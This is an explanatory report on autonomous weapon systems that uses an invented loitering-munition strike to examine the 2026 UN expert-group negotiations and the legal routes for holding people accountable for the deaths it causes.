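# Explaining the Lethal Effects of Autonomous Weapons: Operator Feedback, Knowledge of System Limits and Accountability

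## What has to be explained, and to whom

An autonomous weapon system is one that can identify, select and engage a target, meaning use force against it, without an operator stepping in. Since the 1970s, warships have carried radar-guided guns that track and shoot at incoming missiles by themselves once a sailor has switched them to automatic. Other autonomous weapons are drones that search an area and attack whatever matches a stored description. Countries already develop and use weapons that select targets and apply force on their own, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

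The lethal effects of an engagement are the deaths it causes, intended or not, including who died, where and when. With an autonomous weapon, there may be no one who chose the target, and that is the person who would naturally be asked to explain the deaths. The operator activates or supervises the weapon and may be able to stop it. The commander who authorised its use is often someone else, and possibly neither of them chose the individual truck or soldier it hit.

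### Which weapons count

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary weapons. On 4 September 2026, the treaty's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) adopted by consensus a report with elements for a possible future instrument. Paragraph 25, as quoted by the legal scholar Aurel Sari in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), describes such a system as at least one weapon combined with other technical parts, all "operating together", which can identify, select and engage a target with fatal results, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

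Whether a system meets the characterisation depends on what it can do. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, read into the record just before the adoption that neither a system's design purpose nor its primary function matters. A ship's gun that could bring down a crewed aircraft is therefore not excluded just because its makers built it to stop missiles.

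The chair also distinguished between a "specific group of targets" and a class of targets. A particular enemy formation that the people planning an attack have themselves identified is a specific group, and a weapon sent against it may fall outside the characterisation. If the planners instead give the system a class, such as any armoured vehicle in the valley, and let the software choose which vehicles to hit, the weapon stays within the characterisation. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), similarly provided that an operator's setting of the target parameters does not by itself take a system out of the category.

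Software that only recommends targets is different. A program may rank buildings by how likely they are to be command posts and show the list to an analyst, who accepts or rejects each entry. The analyst has then selected the target, perhaps hastily, and can at least say why. In practice the distinction is less firm. Sari describes networks in which one unit's sensor feeds an analysis program elsewhere, that program's output feeds a third unit's weapon, and the nodes doing each job change with the circumstances. If the analyst is removed from such a chain, the recommending program becomes part of an autonomous weapon. Earlier drafts had required the components to be "functionally integrated". In den Bosch thinks the new wording means the same, but Sari doubts it. Under the looser wording, anyone who has to explain a death may be investigating a "system" that existed in that configuration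 for only a few minutes.

### One engagement from order to damage report

The following engagement and its numbers are invented, and it is deliberately simple. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis* (2026), from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, catalogues more realistic scenarios across several domains of warfare. An army wants to destroy mobile air-defence radars in a valley. It has a loitering munition, a small drone with a warhead that circles until its software finds a match, then dives into the match.

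| Time | What happens | Person, machine or record |
|---|---|---|
| Day before | The commander authorises one munition against radar vehicles in a marked part of the valley, for 40 minutes. Intelligence reports indicate that civilians have left. | Person decides. The written order is a record. |
| 13:30 | The operator loads the target profile, the search area, the time limit and a match threshold of 0.85. | Person decides. The settings file is a record. |
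| 14:00 | The operator launches and activates the munition. | Person decides. The control station logs the launch. |
| 14:00 to 14:21 | Sensors scan the valley, and software scores each vehicle they detect. | Machine decides to pass over every vehicle so far. It stores some images and overwrites others. |
| 14:22 | A truck beside a farm building scores 0.91. The munition turns towards it. | Machine decides. It transmits its last images if the radio link holds. |
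| Seconds later | The operator gets an alert, has eight seconds to abort, and does not. The munition hits the truck. | Person decides, or fails to. The log shows only that no abort command came. |
| 14:50 | A second drone photographs the site. An analyst reports one radar vehicle destroyed. | Person decides what the pictures show. Pictures and report are records. |
| Two days later | A hospital reports two farm workers dead. | A record from outside the army. |

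"Decides" is shorthand in the rows for the machine. The software compared 0.91 with 0.85, a value a person had chosen earlier that day. Someone also chose the target profile, perhaps an engineer years before.

The 14:22 row shows how this case differs from ordinary artillery. *Targeting people* (2019), by the advocacy group Article 36, describes this arrangement, in which those who plan the attack fix no particular time and place for the use of force, and sensors, classification software and the weapon itself carry out their decision without anyone evaluating the sensor data first. An operator who has an alert and eight seconds to act on it is at best a partial exception. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), identifies the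 same core problem. The environment triggers the weapon, so its user does not know or choose the specific target or the exact time and place. Here the commander knew the target type (radar vehicles), the valley and the 40-minute period, but did not know about the truck, the farm or the strike time of 14:22.

### What happened, why that target, why there

Someone who asks the army to explain the two deaths could be asking any of three things.

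They could be asking what physically happened. The blast may have killed two people standing behind the truck, or it may have set off fuel in the farm building, or the workers may have died from a shell that someone else fired in the same hour. An investigator can use fragments, photographs, medical evidence and the flight log to settle this without learning why the munition dived at that truck.

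Or they may want to know why the system engaged that target, which requires a causal account of inputs, software version and settings. Suppose engineers replay the stored images and find that a water tank on a raised frame had much the same outline as a radar antenna. That may fully explain what the software did, but it does not show whether the army had tested the profile against farm machinery, or whether the commander had reason to expect any in the valley. It also does not establish that the munition, rather than the shell, killed the two workers.

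Someone may instead ask why people chose to use this weapon in this place. The commander might answer that the radars threatened aircraft, that reports placed the civilians elsewhere, and that artillery would have done more damage. All of this could be true whether the munition malfunctioned or worked as its makers intended.

If the truck really had been a radar vehicle and the workers had just happened to be walking past, it would be easy to explain why the system engaged it, since it searched for a radar and found one. Nearly everything left to explain would concern the human choices, including what the commander expected about civilians near the road and whether the operator could have seen the workers in time. Deaths can still need explaining when the system identifies its target correctly, and better classification software would not explain them.

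A target can also be unlawful even when the software recognises the object correctly. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then goes back to carrying only civilians before the strike. The bus looks the same throughout, so a profile that matches shapes will not register the change in use. The ICRC concludes that states should confine autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and military radars, where the risk of such a change is much lower.

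### The rules that the explanation has to meet

Three rules of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, matter most here. Under distinction, attackers may target only combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. Under proportionality, they may not attack even a lawful target if they expect the incidental harm to civilians to be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Under precautions, they must do everything feasible to check that the target is military, choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be disproportionate.

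Proportionality depends on what people expected, and precautions on what they could feasibly have done, so the number of dead alone neither shows a violation nor rules one out. Boulanin and colleagues add that civilian harm and military advantage are hard to quantify, and harder still to express in the same unit, while the weapon works from sensor readings and stored profiles. The match scores from the valley will not contain a proportionality assessment. If one was made, a person made it and must be able to explain it.

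Where an account should start depends on when the attack began, and lawyers disagree about when an attack with an autonomous weapon begins. Boulanin and colleagues put it at activation, because from then on anyone in the search area who fits the profile is in danger, even if no sensor has detected them yet. Others hold that the attack begins when the system detects or selects a target. In the valley, the two moments are up to 22 minutes apart. If the attack began at 14:00, the inquiry should examine what the commander and operator expected at launch, and the duty to call off the attack continues from then. If it began at 14:22, only the operator could have expected anything, and had eight seconds to think. The first view seems more workable for accountability, because it focuses the inquiry on a moment when somebody was making a choice.

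### Predictable, reliable, traceable, explainable

Diplomats and engineers use four words for the properties that make such accounts possible, but often fail to distinguish between them. On 3 September 2026, after the chair's latest draft had dropped "explainable", the University of Nottingham's delegation proposed a definition for each word. The United Nations' transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records the definitions.

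Traceability, in the Nottingham wording, is "recording, retaining, and reconstructing" a system's inputs, outputs and behaviour. A drone can be traceable without being explainable. If it stores every image, score and software version, engineers can rerun an engagement and get the same score of 0.91 each time. But if its classifier is a large neural network, they may still be unable to tell what in the image produced that score.

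Explainability means understanding a system's inputs, outputs, behaviour and performance under foreseeable conditions of use. An old pressure-plate landmine is fully explainable because it goes off when there is enough weight on the plate. But it keeps no record of what stepped on it or when, so it is not traceable.

Reliability is the "probability of correct function" and of the anticipated effects. A classifier that labels 98 of 100 test images correctly is fairly reliable. But if its testers cannot work out what distinguishes the two it gets wrong, nobody can tell a commander where to expect the next error. The system is then reliable, but its individual errors, which are what matter to the people near the target, are unpredictable.

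Predictability means "reliably anticipating" a system's outputs, behaviour and performance under foreseeable conditions. A heat-seeking system that loses its target whenever the target passes in front of sun-warmed rock is predictable in this sense, but unreliable in a rocky desert. Boulanin and colleagues point out that fixed rules do not guarantee predictability. Even where engineers have written every rule ("if x happens, do y"), the consequences depend on what is around the target when the system applies the rule.

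The Nottingham definitions are useful, but the one for explainability has two gaps. It covers only foreseeable conditions of use, although the engagements that most need explaining often happen in conditions nobody foresaw. It also does not specify who needs to understand the explanation. An engineer may easily understand a chart of pixel weights that a judge cannot use. A fuller definition would be the degree to which people can understand why a system produced an output or effect, in terms that help them make the decision they have to make.

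### Who asks

Those decisions vary a good deal:

- The commander has to settle whether to launch the next munition. A partial answer within the hour is worth more than a full one in six months.
- An investigator needs all three answers, with the evidence behind each. Under the December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS, states would have to maintain effective internal mechanisms for investigating and reporting incidents that may involve violations of IHL.
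- A court looks at particular people and at what they knew, expected and did. The same draft rules out transferring responsibility to a machine, though how to divide it among commander, operator and manufacturer is a dispute of its own.
- Another state may ask because the dead were its nationals, because the strike landed on its territory, or because it supplied the weapon.
- The victims' families may have to start with the most basic facts: whether this weapon killed their relative, and whose it was.

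Commanders, investigators, courts and states can all be accountable authorities, meaning that they must give or receive an account and can face or impose sanctions. The family of someone killed can demand an answer but cannot sanction anyone, and it usually has the least evidence.

Even governments may disagree over access to the evidence. On the day of the adoption, Turkey stated its understanding that nothing in the GGE's report requires states to share proprietary technologies, source code or training data (the statement is in the same United Nations transcript as the chair's reading of paragraph 25). A foreign ministry that asks why the munition selected that truck could be refused an answer on those grounds, even if the engineers already know about the water tank.

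## The standard: what law and policy ask for

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so a foreign ministry that asks why the munition dived at that truck has to rely on other sources. The general law of armed conflict binds the army, but its drafters did not have software in mind. The non-binding elements that the GGE adopted in September 2026 address these weapons specifically. The army may also have a published policy that the ministry can cite. The clearest demand for explainable weapons is in a policy of this kind, which the government that wrote it can change at any time.

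### The December 2025 text

The GGE on LAWS negotiated from a "rolling text", a draft that its chair kept revising. The draft as it stood on 18 December 2025 has five numbered boxes. Box III contains the prohibitions and the measures of human control, box IV covers the steps that states should take before and throughout a weapon's service, and box V covers accountability. The table shows how the provisions most relevant to explanation apply to the engagement in the valley.

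| Provision | Verb | In the valley |
|---|---|---|
| No use if nobody can anticipate and limit the effects of an attack as IHL requires (III) | "prohibited" | The commander needs a sound idea of what 40 minutes over farmland could do. |
| Testing and evaluation, including realistic simulations, so that people understand the system's capabilities, limitations and likely effects (IV) | "should" | Testers run the radar profile against farm machinery. |
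| Guidance, training and instructions for operators and the chain of command (IV and V) | "should" | The commander and the operator learn what the munition mistakes for a radar. |
| Measures against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking (IV) | "should" | The operator does not take a score of 0.91 as proof. |
| Understandable human-machine interfaces (V) | "should" | The operator can make sense of the alert in eight seconds. |
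| Individual accountability, within a responsible chain of human command (V) | "must" | Somebody answers for the launch. |
| Effective internal mechanisms for investigating and reporting incidents (V) | "must" | The hospital's report leads to an inquiry. |

An investigation is mandatory, but nearly everything that would give the investigator evidence is only recommended. An army could therefore meet this obligation by opening an inquiry that can establish little more than that nobody had tested the target profile on farmland and that the operator's course never covered false matches.

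The provisions are also vague. States should make sure that people understand the system's limits, but the text doesn't specify how well, and it identifies those people only in the point about training. It calls for an "understandable" interface without specifying what the interface has to show. A screen that displays "match 0.91" in large, clear type arguably qualifies, though it gives the operator no reason to suspect that the object is a water tank. The provisions don't cover record-keeping.

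The December text refers to effects that those responsible can "adequately" anticipate and control, and to limits that people understand. This plainer language covers some of the same ideas as "predictable", "reliable", "traceable" and "explainable", but none of those words appears in the text.

### One week in September

By the time the GGE met for its final session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, the chair's draft included all four words, in subparagraph 40C. Judging by the British delegation's comments in the United Nations transcript, the subparagraph's first sentence dealt with predictability and reliability, and its second with making a system's performance, behaviour and outputs predictable, explainable and traceable.

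Mexico welcomed the addition as a foundation for meaningful human control and accountability. Spain called the terms cornerstones of compliance with IHL. Peru wanted to keep predictability and reliability and to mention the traceability and explainability of a system's effects. Panama sided with what it described as a very large number of states that wanted 40C left unchanged. Ukraine defended predictability and reliability as "ordinary common sense", arguing that any responsible person who uses such a weapon or commands its use will want both.

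Another group could accept the words only with a qualifier. France proposed putting "adequately" or "sufficiently" in front of them, and Australia, Singapore and Japan agreed. Singapore's reason was that several delegations, including the United Arab Emirates, kept asking how predictable and how reliable a system had to be. Australia gave the most useful answer, that a system should be predictable and explainable enough to inform the human judgement the law requires. This at least ties the standard to a purpose. No weapon is perfectly predictable, so an unqualified requirement would either rule out every weapon or, more likely, come to mean nothing. The drawback of a qualifier is that the state using the weapon would decide what was adequate.

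The United Kingdom's delegate pointed out that none of the terms has a distinct legal meaning, and warned that diplomats might misread "traceable" in particular as meaning that a weapon can be traced back to an accountable decision-maker. The term normally means that people can reconstruct how a system arrived at its outputs. Since that is close to explainability, the UK suggested referring to explainability alone.

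The warning about the word was fair, but the suggested merger would have allowed weapons that keep no record of what they did. The pressure-plate mine from the previous section is fully explainable and keeps no record. A state that fielded a more complicated weapon, well understood by its engineers but with no log, would have met the British wording. An investigator would then know how such weapons generally behave but have no evidence of what this one did at 14:22.

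Delegations at the same meeting also disagreed about testing. The draft no longer included the word "realistic" before "simulations" or "variable" before "environments". Mexico and Australia wanted "realistic" back, and Ukraine argued that simulations must reproduce the actual circumstances of use. Utrecht University's delegation, which also spoke for the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security, objected that without "variable" a state could test in a narrow range of surroundings that had little to do with where it meant to fight. It proposed "representative and anticipated" environments instead, and Mexico could accept a similar proposal from the ICRC. The UK wanted simulations only "when necessary", because a state might establish a weapon's performance by other means. In the valley case, a munition that had passed every test on an empty range would satisfy a bare requirement of "testing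 and evaluation", but it would not satisfy a requirement for representative environments unless the tests had included farm machinery.

On Thursday 3 September the chair circulated a revised draft that kept "predictable", "reliable" and "traceable" but dropped "explainable", nearly the reverse of what the UK had asked for. Chile said it was ready to join a consensus but recorded its concern about the omission, according to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots also objected. By then, most delegations that spoke were more worried about losing the whole package than about the omission. Norway's delegate called the draft a "razor-thin landing zone" and warned that weakening it further would make it hard to touch down. Human Rights Watch (2026), an advocacy group that supports a treaty, had urged states during the session to adopt the draft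 as it stood or strengthen it.

### What the group adopted

States weakened the text further. On Friday evening they stopped the clock, a diplomatic practice that let them finish late without formally missing the deadline, and they adopted the report early on Saturday. The final version also left out the remaining three words. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) lists the removal of all references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability among the changes. Human Rights Watch blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States" for the weaker text, but doesn't specify who objected to which word.

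A requirement of understanding did remain. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory committee's session, records the chair, Robert in den Bosch, presenting the report the following week. He described a broad range of risk-mitigation measures for the various stages of a weapon's life. In his summary, these measures rest on a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of the weapons in different circumstances "can be understood". Because the requirement covers effects, it applies to the deaths of the two farm workers. But the passive wording leaves open who must be able to understand them. If an engineer at the manufacturer is enough, the commander may know very little.

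On the four properties, the adopted report ended up roughly where the December text had started. The other deletions weakened it more. Human Rights Watch reports that the final version dropped its references to design and development and to ethical considerations, and narrowed its scope from international law as a whole to IHL. The December text had both references and the broader scope. It also had a provision that states should refrain from making, acquiring or transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL. The chair had already removed that provision by Thursday, which Cuba, Chile, New Zealand and the Philippines regretted.

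The loss of design and development is probably the most serious one for anyone who has to explain a death. The error in the valley began when somebody drew up a target profile that could not tell an antenna from a water tank. Under a text about use, questions go to the commander and the operator, who had no part in drawing up that profile.

The United States and Russia also forced the deletion of a requirement that humans review targets selected by artificial intelligence, according to a Washington Post report cited in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). A human reviewer could at least have explained why the truck looked like a radar.

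Even the firm wording that remains may add little to existing law. Before the adoption, Turkey stated that it accepted the elements only on the understanding that they create no new legal obligations. It reads "must" as restating duties that a given state already has, and it does not accept that treaty duties bind states that are not parties to the treaty. It also reads the references to control and human judgement as setting no standard beyond existing IHL, and as not requiring constant direct control of a weapon in every phase of use (all from the United Nations transcript). One state's reading does not settle what the text means, but the report itself describes its contents as elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which leaves room for Turkey's reading.

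### Whether existing law already requires this

If "must" only restates existing duties, it matters what those duties are. Some delegations in Geneva maintained that IHL does not require predictability, explainability or the rest. Utrecht University's delegation argued that it does, at least by implication, using predictability as its example. No IHL treaty contains a separate rule that weapons must be predictable, but an attacker cannot assess proportionality or take precautions without some ability to foresee what the attack will do. The delegation therefore called predictability an "implicit operational necessity".

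This seems right, and the same reasoning applies to reliability. Suppose tests show that the munition dives at a civilian vehicle in 2 of every 100 flights over open desert and 15 of every 100 over farmland, and that each such strike kills two people on average. The expected civilian deaths from wrong targets are 0.04 per launch over desert (0.02 × 2) and 0.30 over farmland (0.15 × 2). A commander who knows only the desert figure and launches over farmland underestimates this harm by a factor of more than seven. IHL sets no maximum error rate, but a commander can hardly assess proportionality without an error rate, or with one from the wrong terrain.

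The commander in this example, though, does not need to know why the software makes mistakes, because a well-measured figure of 15 per cent is enough to do the weighing. The argument that works for predictability and reliability therefore does not apply to explainability, at least not before the first use.

The case for requiring an explanation is stronger after something has gone wrong. Once the hospital has reported two dead, a commander considering another launch can no longer rely on the old figures, because the valley may contain something the testers never encountered. If engineers trace the error to raised water tanks, the commander can keep the next munition away from farms that have them. If they cannot find the cause, the commander can still comply with the law by grounding the weapon or confining it to places with no civilians. IHL then requires an explanation only if the army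 wants to keep using the weapon in places like this valley. This duty is narrower than Spain's "cornerstone" suggests, but it may well be the one that matters to an army in the middle of a campaign.

Traceability has a different basis. States must suppress violations of IHL, and an investigator can hardly establish a violation without evidence of what the weapon did and what people knew. It is far less clear how detailed that evidence has to be.

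The UK objects that the words have no distinct legal meaning. The objection has some force, even though IHL is full of open-ended words such as "feasible" and "excessive". Military lawyers apply those words every day, but they have decades of manuals, commentaries and judgments to guide them. Without similar guidance on explainability, a government accused of fielding an insufficiently explainable weapon could spend the whole dispute arguing over the definition.

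Utrecht's delegation conceded that the uncertainty was "a valid concern" and said states should therefore write the substance of each property into the individual provisions rather than rely on four labels in one subparagraph. In its view, much of that substance was already there. The ban on weapons with effects that nobody can anticipate covers predictability, the provisions on testing and on bias in data partly cover reliability, and the requirement that people understand a system's expected use and effects covers explainability. Traceability had the least support elsewhere in the draft, so the delegation proposed a sentence on keeping operational logs. If 40C were deleted, it said, the substance would survive. Two days later the labels had been removed but "understood" remained, so the delegation's account of which provisions cover each property may now be the best guide to how much the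 adopted report still covers.

Since 2021, the ICRC has recommended a firmer rule, under which states would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. This would be new law, although the ICRC bases it largely on the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks. The proposal covers the weapon's effects rather than each output of the software, which makes it easier to defend than a requirement to give reasons for every match score.

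The most concrete duty in existing law applies before a weapon enters service. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, obliges its parties to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. Lawyers conducting this review need to know how the weapon behaves and where it fails. The duty does not bind states that are not parties, such as Turkey and the United States. Ukraine told the September meeting that some states outside the Protocol have effective review procedures, while some parties have none.

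Because software changes, it is harder to say when a review is required. Under the December text, states review modifications with a "significant impact" on how a system identifies, selects and engages targets. The September draft used "substantial", and the UK preferred "material", as the more familiar standard in legal review. Under any of these terms, a new target profile for the munition would presumably require review and a change to the colour of the operator's screen would not, but the need to review a slightly lower match threshold could be disputed.

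It is also unclear which components need review. Aurel Sari points out in EJIL: Talk! that the adopted characterisation depends on what components are capable of. Sensors and analysis programs that are not weapons may therefore need an Article 36 review because their output could feed a targeting cycle that includes an autonomous weapon. Sari doubts whether states intended this. If they did not, a reviewer may approve the munition without examining the program that supplies its targets.

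### November: an instrument with no settled status

The GGE recommended that the convention's Seventh Review Conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. By then, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating a treaty, including 70 of the convention's parties, a majority. Austria told the preparatory committee that another mandate only to deliberate would resolve nothing. Russia said that it saw no convincing argument for any further restriction, and that each state should decide for itself what form human control takes.

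The conference met in Geneva in the third week of November 2026. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), an advocate's newsletter that is openly disappointed in tone, gives the fullest account of its last days. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. By Thursday evening, every operative part of the proposal was in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed wording. Friday's compromise was a "framework protocol", but apparently nobody in the room could explain what the term meant.

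During the night, the supporters of a treaty made repeated concessions. The protocol became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At around two in the morning, the proposal on the screen was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia rejected both the word "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions, and by half past three both were gone. On Saturday 21 November, states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

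Løvold concludes that Russia and the United States each kept a veto over any later move to binding rules. Every other party kept one too, because the convention works by consensus. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) likewise describes a watered-down agreement that left open whether future measures would be binding. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that the 128 parties will go on talking until 2028.

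Until then, and perhaps long after, the provisions on understanding a weapon's effects remain at most a political commitment. A court cannot convict a commander for ignoring them, but a lawyer might cite them as evidence of what states considered prudent in 2026, for instance when arguing over which precautions were feasible. A parliament or an ally can also ask a defence ministry whether it follows them. The older rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions are still binding.

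### National and alliance policies

The United States has had a policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. The current text of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, dates from 25 January 2023 and appears still to be in force; Sari (2026) cites it in a working paper on target selection. The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

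It is more specific on several points than anything the GGE produced. Trained operators must be able to readily understand the interface, a requirement that resembles the December text. But the interface must also give them feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. The military services must set up training and doctrine so that operators and commanders understand what the autonomous functions can and cannot do in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes. In the valley, the control station would have to show the operator more than a match score, for instance whether the camera was working and whether an abort command would still get through.

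The 2023 revision added a requirement that "relevant personnel" be able to see into, audit and explain the technologies and data sources on which a system relies, according to an annotated edition of the directive by Scharre (2023) of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. The requirement covers the technologies and data, but does not clearly extend to a particular output such as the 0.91. The system itself need not generate explanations, and the relevant personnel could be engineers a long way from the operator. The requirement is also proportionate to the potential consequences of an unintended engagement or of interference with the system, so a net-firing drone would have to meet a lower standard than a loitering munition.

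Scharre also reads another paragraph of the directive as ruling out autonomous weapons with no bounds in time and geography. Such bounds make a strike much easier to explain. If a weapon has a marked search area and a 40-minute limit, an investigator has a finite number of vehicles to consider.

The United States is among the governments blamed for weakening the Geneva text, even though the Pentagon's own directive includes the word "explainable." The two positions are compatible because the Pentagon interprets its directive itself and can amend it, whereas other governments could have held the United States to the word in an international instrument. Still, the department's willingness to adopt the requirement suggests that it did not consider explainability meaningless or technically unachievable.

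America's allies have similar language. NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI, which its members adopted in 2021, include "explainability and traceability", which requires AI applications to be appropriately understandable and transparent. The United States, the United Kingdom, France and Turkey are all members. The British Ministry of Defence went somewhat further in 2022, with a principle that the relevant people must appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and that designers must build in the means for them to do so. Read literally, this covers the 0.91 score, so an operator with eight seconds to decide would be entitled to some indication of what in the image had produced it. The principle would not entitle the foreign ministry or the farm workers' families to anything, because these are a government's instructions to its own staff.

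## Deciding who must answer and what the explanation must show

The deaths of the two farm workers could lead to a claim against the state that launched the munition, a war-crimes charge against the commander and a disciplinary hearing for the operator. Each proceeding would need different facts about the strike. For example, the engineers' finding about the water tank could help acquit a commander who had never heard of the problem, and also support a claim that the state had tested its weapon badly.

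The table applies the four main routes to the valley. Some of its facts are new and, like the rest of the case, invented.

| Route | What someone has to show | Explanation that helps to prove it | Explanation that can defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| State responsibility | The state's own people breached one of its obligations | Nobody had trained the operator on false matches | Another force's shell killed the workers |
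| War crime | A serious violation of IHL, with intent or knowledge (under some laws, recklessness) | A message warned the commander that the profile matches farm water tanks | The commander had a clean test report and good reason to think the farm was empty |
| Command responsibility | A subordinate's crime that the commander knew or should have known about and did not prevent or punish | Complaints had reached headquarters that the operator was knowingly attacking farms | The operator honestly took the truck for a radar vehicle, so there was no crime |
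| Military discipline | Breach of an order or a duty of care | The operator skipped a check that the manual required | The manual required no such check, or eight seconds was too short for it |

### Claims against the state

A state is responsible when a soldier, or anyone else whose conduct counts as the state's own, breaches one of its international obligations. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) calls state responsibility the baseline framework because it covers every rule of IHL, includes failures to act and does not depend on finding a guilty individual. A responsible state must make full reparation and, where circumstances require, give assurances that the breach will not happen again. Under these rules the claimant is another state, so the families depend on their own foreign ministry to act.

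The general rules on state responsibility do not require fault, but the specific obligation a state is accused of breaching may. Additional Protocol I forbids making civilians "the object of attack", and some lawyers read this as covering only deliberate attacks on civilians. On that reading, an attacker does not breach the rule if a munition misidentifies a farm truck as a radar vehicle and strikes it. But an attacker who was reckless or indifferent about whether the target was civilian may have breached the separate ban on indiscriminate attacks.

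Governments also disagree. In a 2021 working paper for the GGE, the United States argued that unintended harm from an accident or malfunction "is not a violation of IHL as such". Switzerland had argued in 2017 that states remain legally responsible for unlawful acts and the resulting harm, even when a malfunction is the cause. An army that attributes the two deaths to a classifier error therefore comes close to having a defence under the American view, but not under the Swiss one.

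The foreign ministry could avoid much of this dispute by relying on duties that apply before an attack. States must train their forces in IHL and make legal advisers available, and parties to the Protocol must review new weapons. Bo and colleagues call these duties "facilitative". A claim based on them requires proof that the state failed to prepare properly, but not proof of what anyone was thinking at 14:22. However, states have never agreed how thorough a review or how good a training course has to be. The accused state also holds the evidence and may refuse to share it.

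### What a war-crimes prosecutor needs

A prosecutor has to connect a serious violation of IHL to a particular person with a particular state of mind. How much the prosecutor must also prove about the physical cause of the harm depends on the law that applies. Under Additional Protocol I, an unlawful attack on civilians is a war crime only if it results in death or injury, so the prosecutor must rule out other causes, such as a shell that landed in the same hour. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, intentionally directing an attack against civilians is a crime even if nobody is hurt.

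Intent is easy to recognise when someone loads a target profile for farm trucks. It also covers a commander who is virtually certain that the munition will hit civilians. Recklessness is a harder case. It means foreseeing a risk of the forbidden result and taking it without justification. Suppose a commander had read that the munition picks a civilian vehicle in 15 of every 100 flights over farmland, and launched it there for a target of little value. Under the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol, recklessness is enough, and the international tribunals have agreed, though the point is still disputed. The Rome Statute generally requires "intent and knowledge", which many scholars take to exclude recklessness, so the commander's guilt could depend on which court hears the case.

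Some national systems also recognise *dolus eventualis*, a form of intent in which the person foresees the harm and accepts it. Scholars disagree about whether the Rome Statute covers it. In either case, the prosecutor needs evidence that the 15 per cent figure reached the commander, because its presence in an engineer's file shows only that the engineer knew. Preferably, the prosecutor would also have evidence of how the commander reacted.

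The weapon's legal review may help here. If the manual includes the reviewers' limits and restricts the munition to open desert, a launch over farmland is evidence of what the commander knew or intended. The same reasoning protects a commander who followed the manual, because, according to Bo and colleagues, users may assume that the people involved at earlier stages acted in good faith. They also report a disagreement about how much users must know. Some lawyers want commanders to understand how a complex weapon arrives at its results, while the experts consulted for the study thought commanders need only know its effects in the particular attack. If the second group is right, a criminal court will seldom need to know what in the image produced the 0.91.

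The operator's position is different, because the operator's only conduct at 14:22 was failing to abort. The law is unsettled on whether failing to stop an unlawful attack counts as committing one. Some national laws allow such a charge, but the negotiators of the Rome Statute dropped a general provision on omissions because they could not agree on its terms. Even where the law allows the charge, the prosecutor would have to show that the operator realised within eight seconds that the truck was civilian.

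The engineer who drew up the target profile is even harder to convict, though the engineer's mistake may best explain the strike. Under the Rome Statute, a person who assists a crime must act "for the purpose of facilitating" it, and an engineer who was merely careless had no such purpose. The engineer may also have done the work years before the armed conflict began, when the law of war crimes did not yet apply.

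### Command responsibility and its missing crime

Command responsibility makes commanders criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates. It does not cover a commander's own order to launch. The mental standard is lower than for committing the crime oneself. The Rome Statute requires only that a military commander "should have known" of the crimes, and the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether the commander "had reason to know". Because of this lower standard, several writers have proposed using command responsibility to hold people accountable for autonomous weapons.

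Command responsibility does not work well in the valley case, because it requires that a subordinate has committed a crime. If the operator honestly believed that the truck carried a radar, the commander had no crime to prevent. A machine has no intent and cannot be punished, which counts against the view that the weapon itself is like a subordinate. States in the GGE have also agreed since 2019 that these weapons should not be anthropomorphised. So the more completely an explanation clears the operator, the weaker this case against the commander becomes.

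The doctrine is more useful where there is a pattern. If operators had learned about the water tanks but kept attacking farms, and complaints had reached headquarters, the prosecutor could ask what the commander did with those complaints. How actively commanders must look for such information is uncertain. Some lawyers would consider a commander negligent for not installing an available software update that the commander knew would make the weapon more accurate.

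The commander must also have had effective control, meaning a real ability to influence what subordinates did. This is usually easy to show for an operator in the same unit. If the munition itself counted as the subordinate, the prosecutor would have to show that the commander could supervise it, correct it and call it back.

### Discipline

Negligence does not satisfy the mental element of a war crime under either treaty, although some states punish certain negligent war crimes under their own law. The strike in the valley is therefore most likely to lead to disciplinary or administrative action. American military law defines simple negligence as a lack of the care that a reasonably careful person would have shown in similar circumstances. The people conducting the hearing need to know what the manual and the orders required, and what the operator did.

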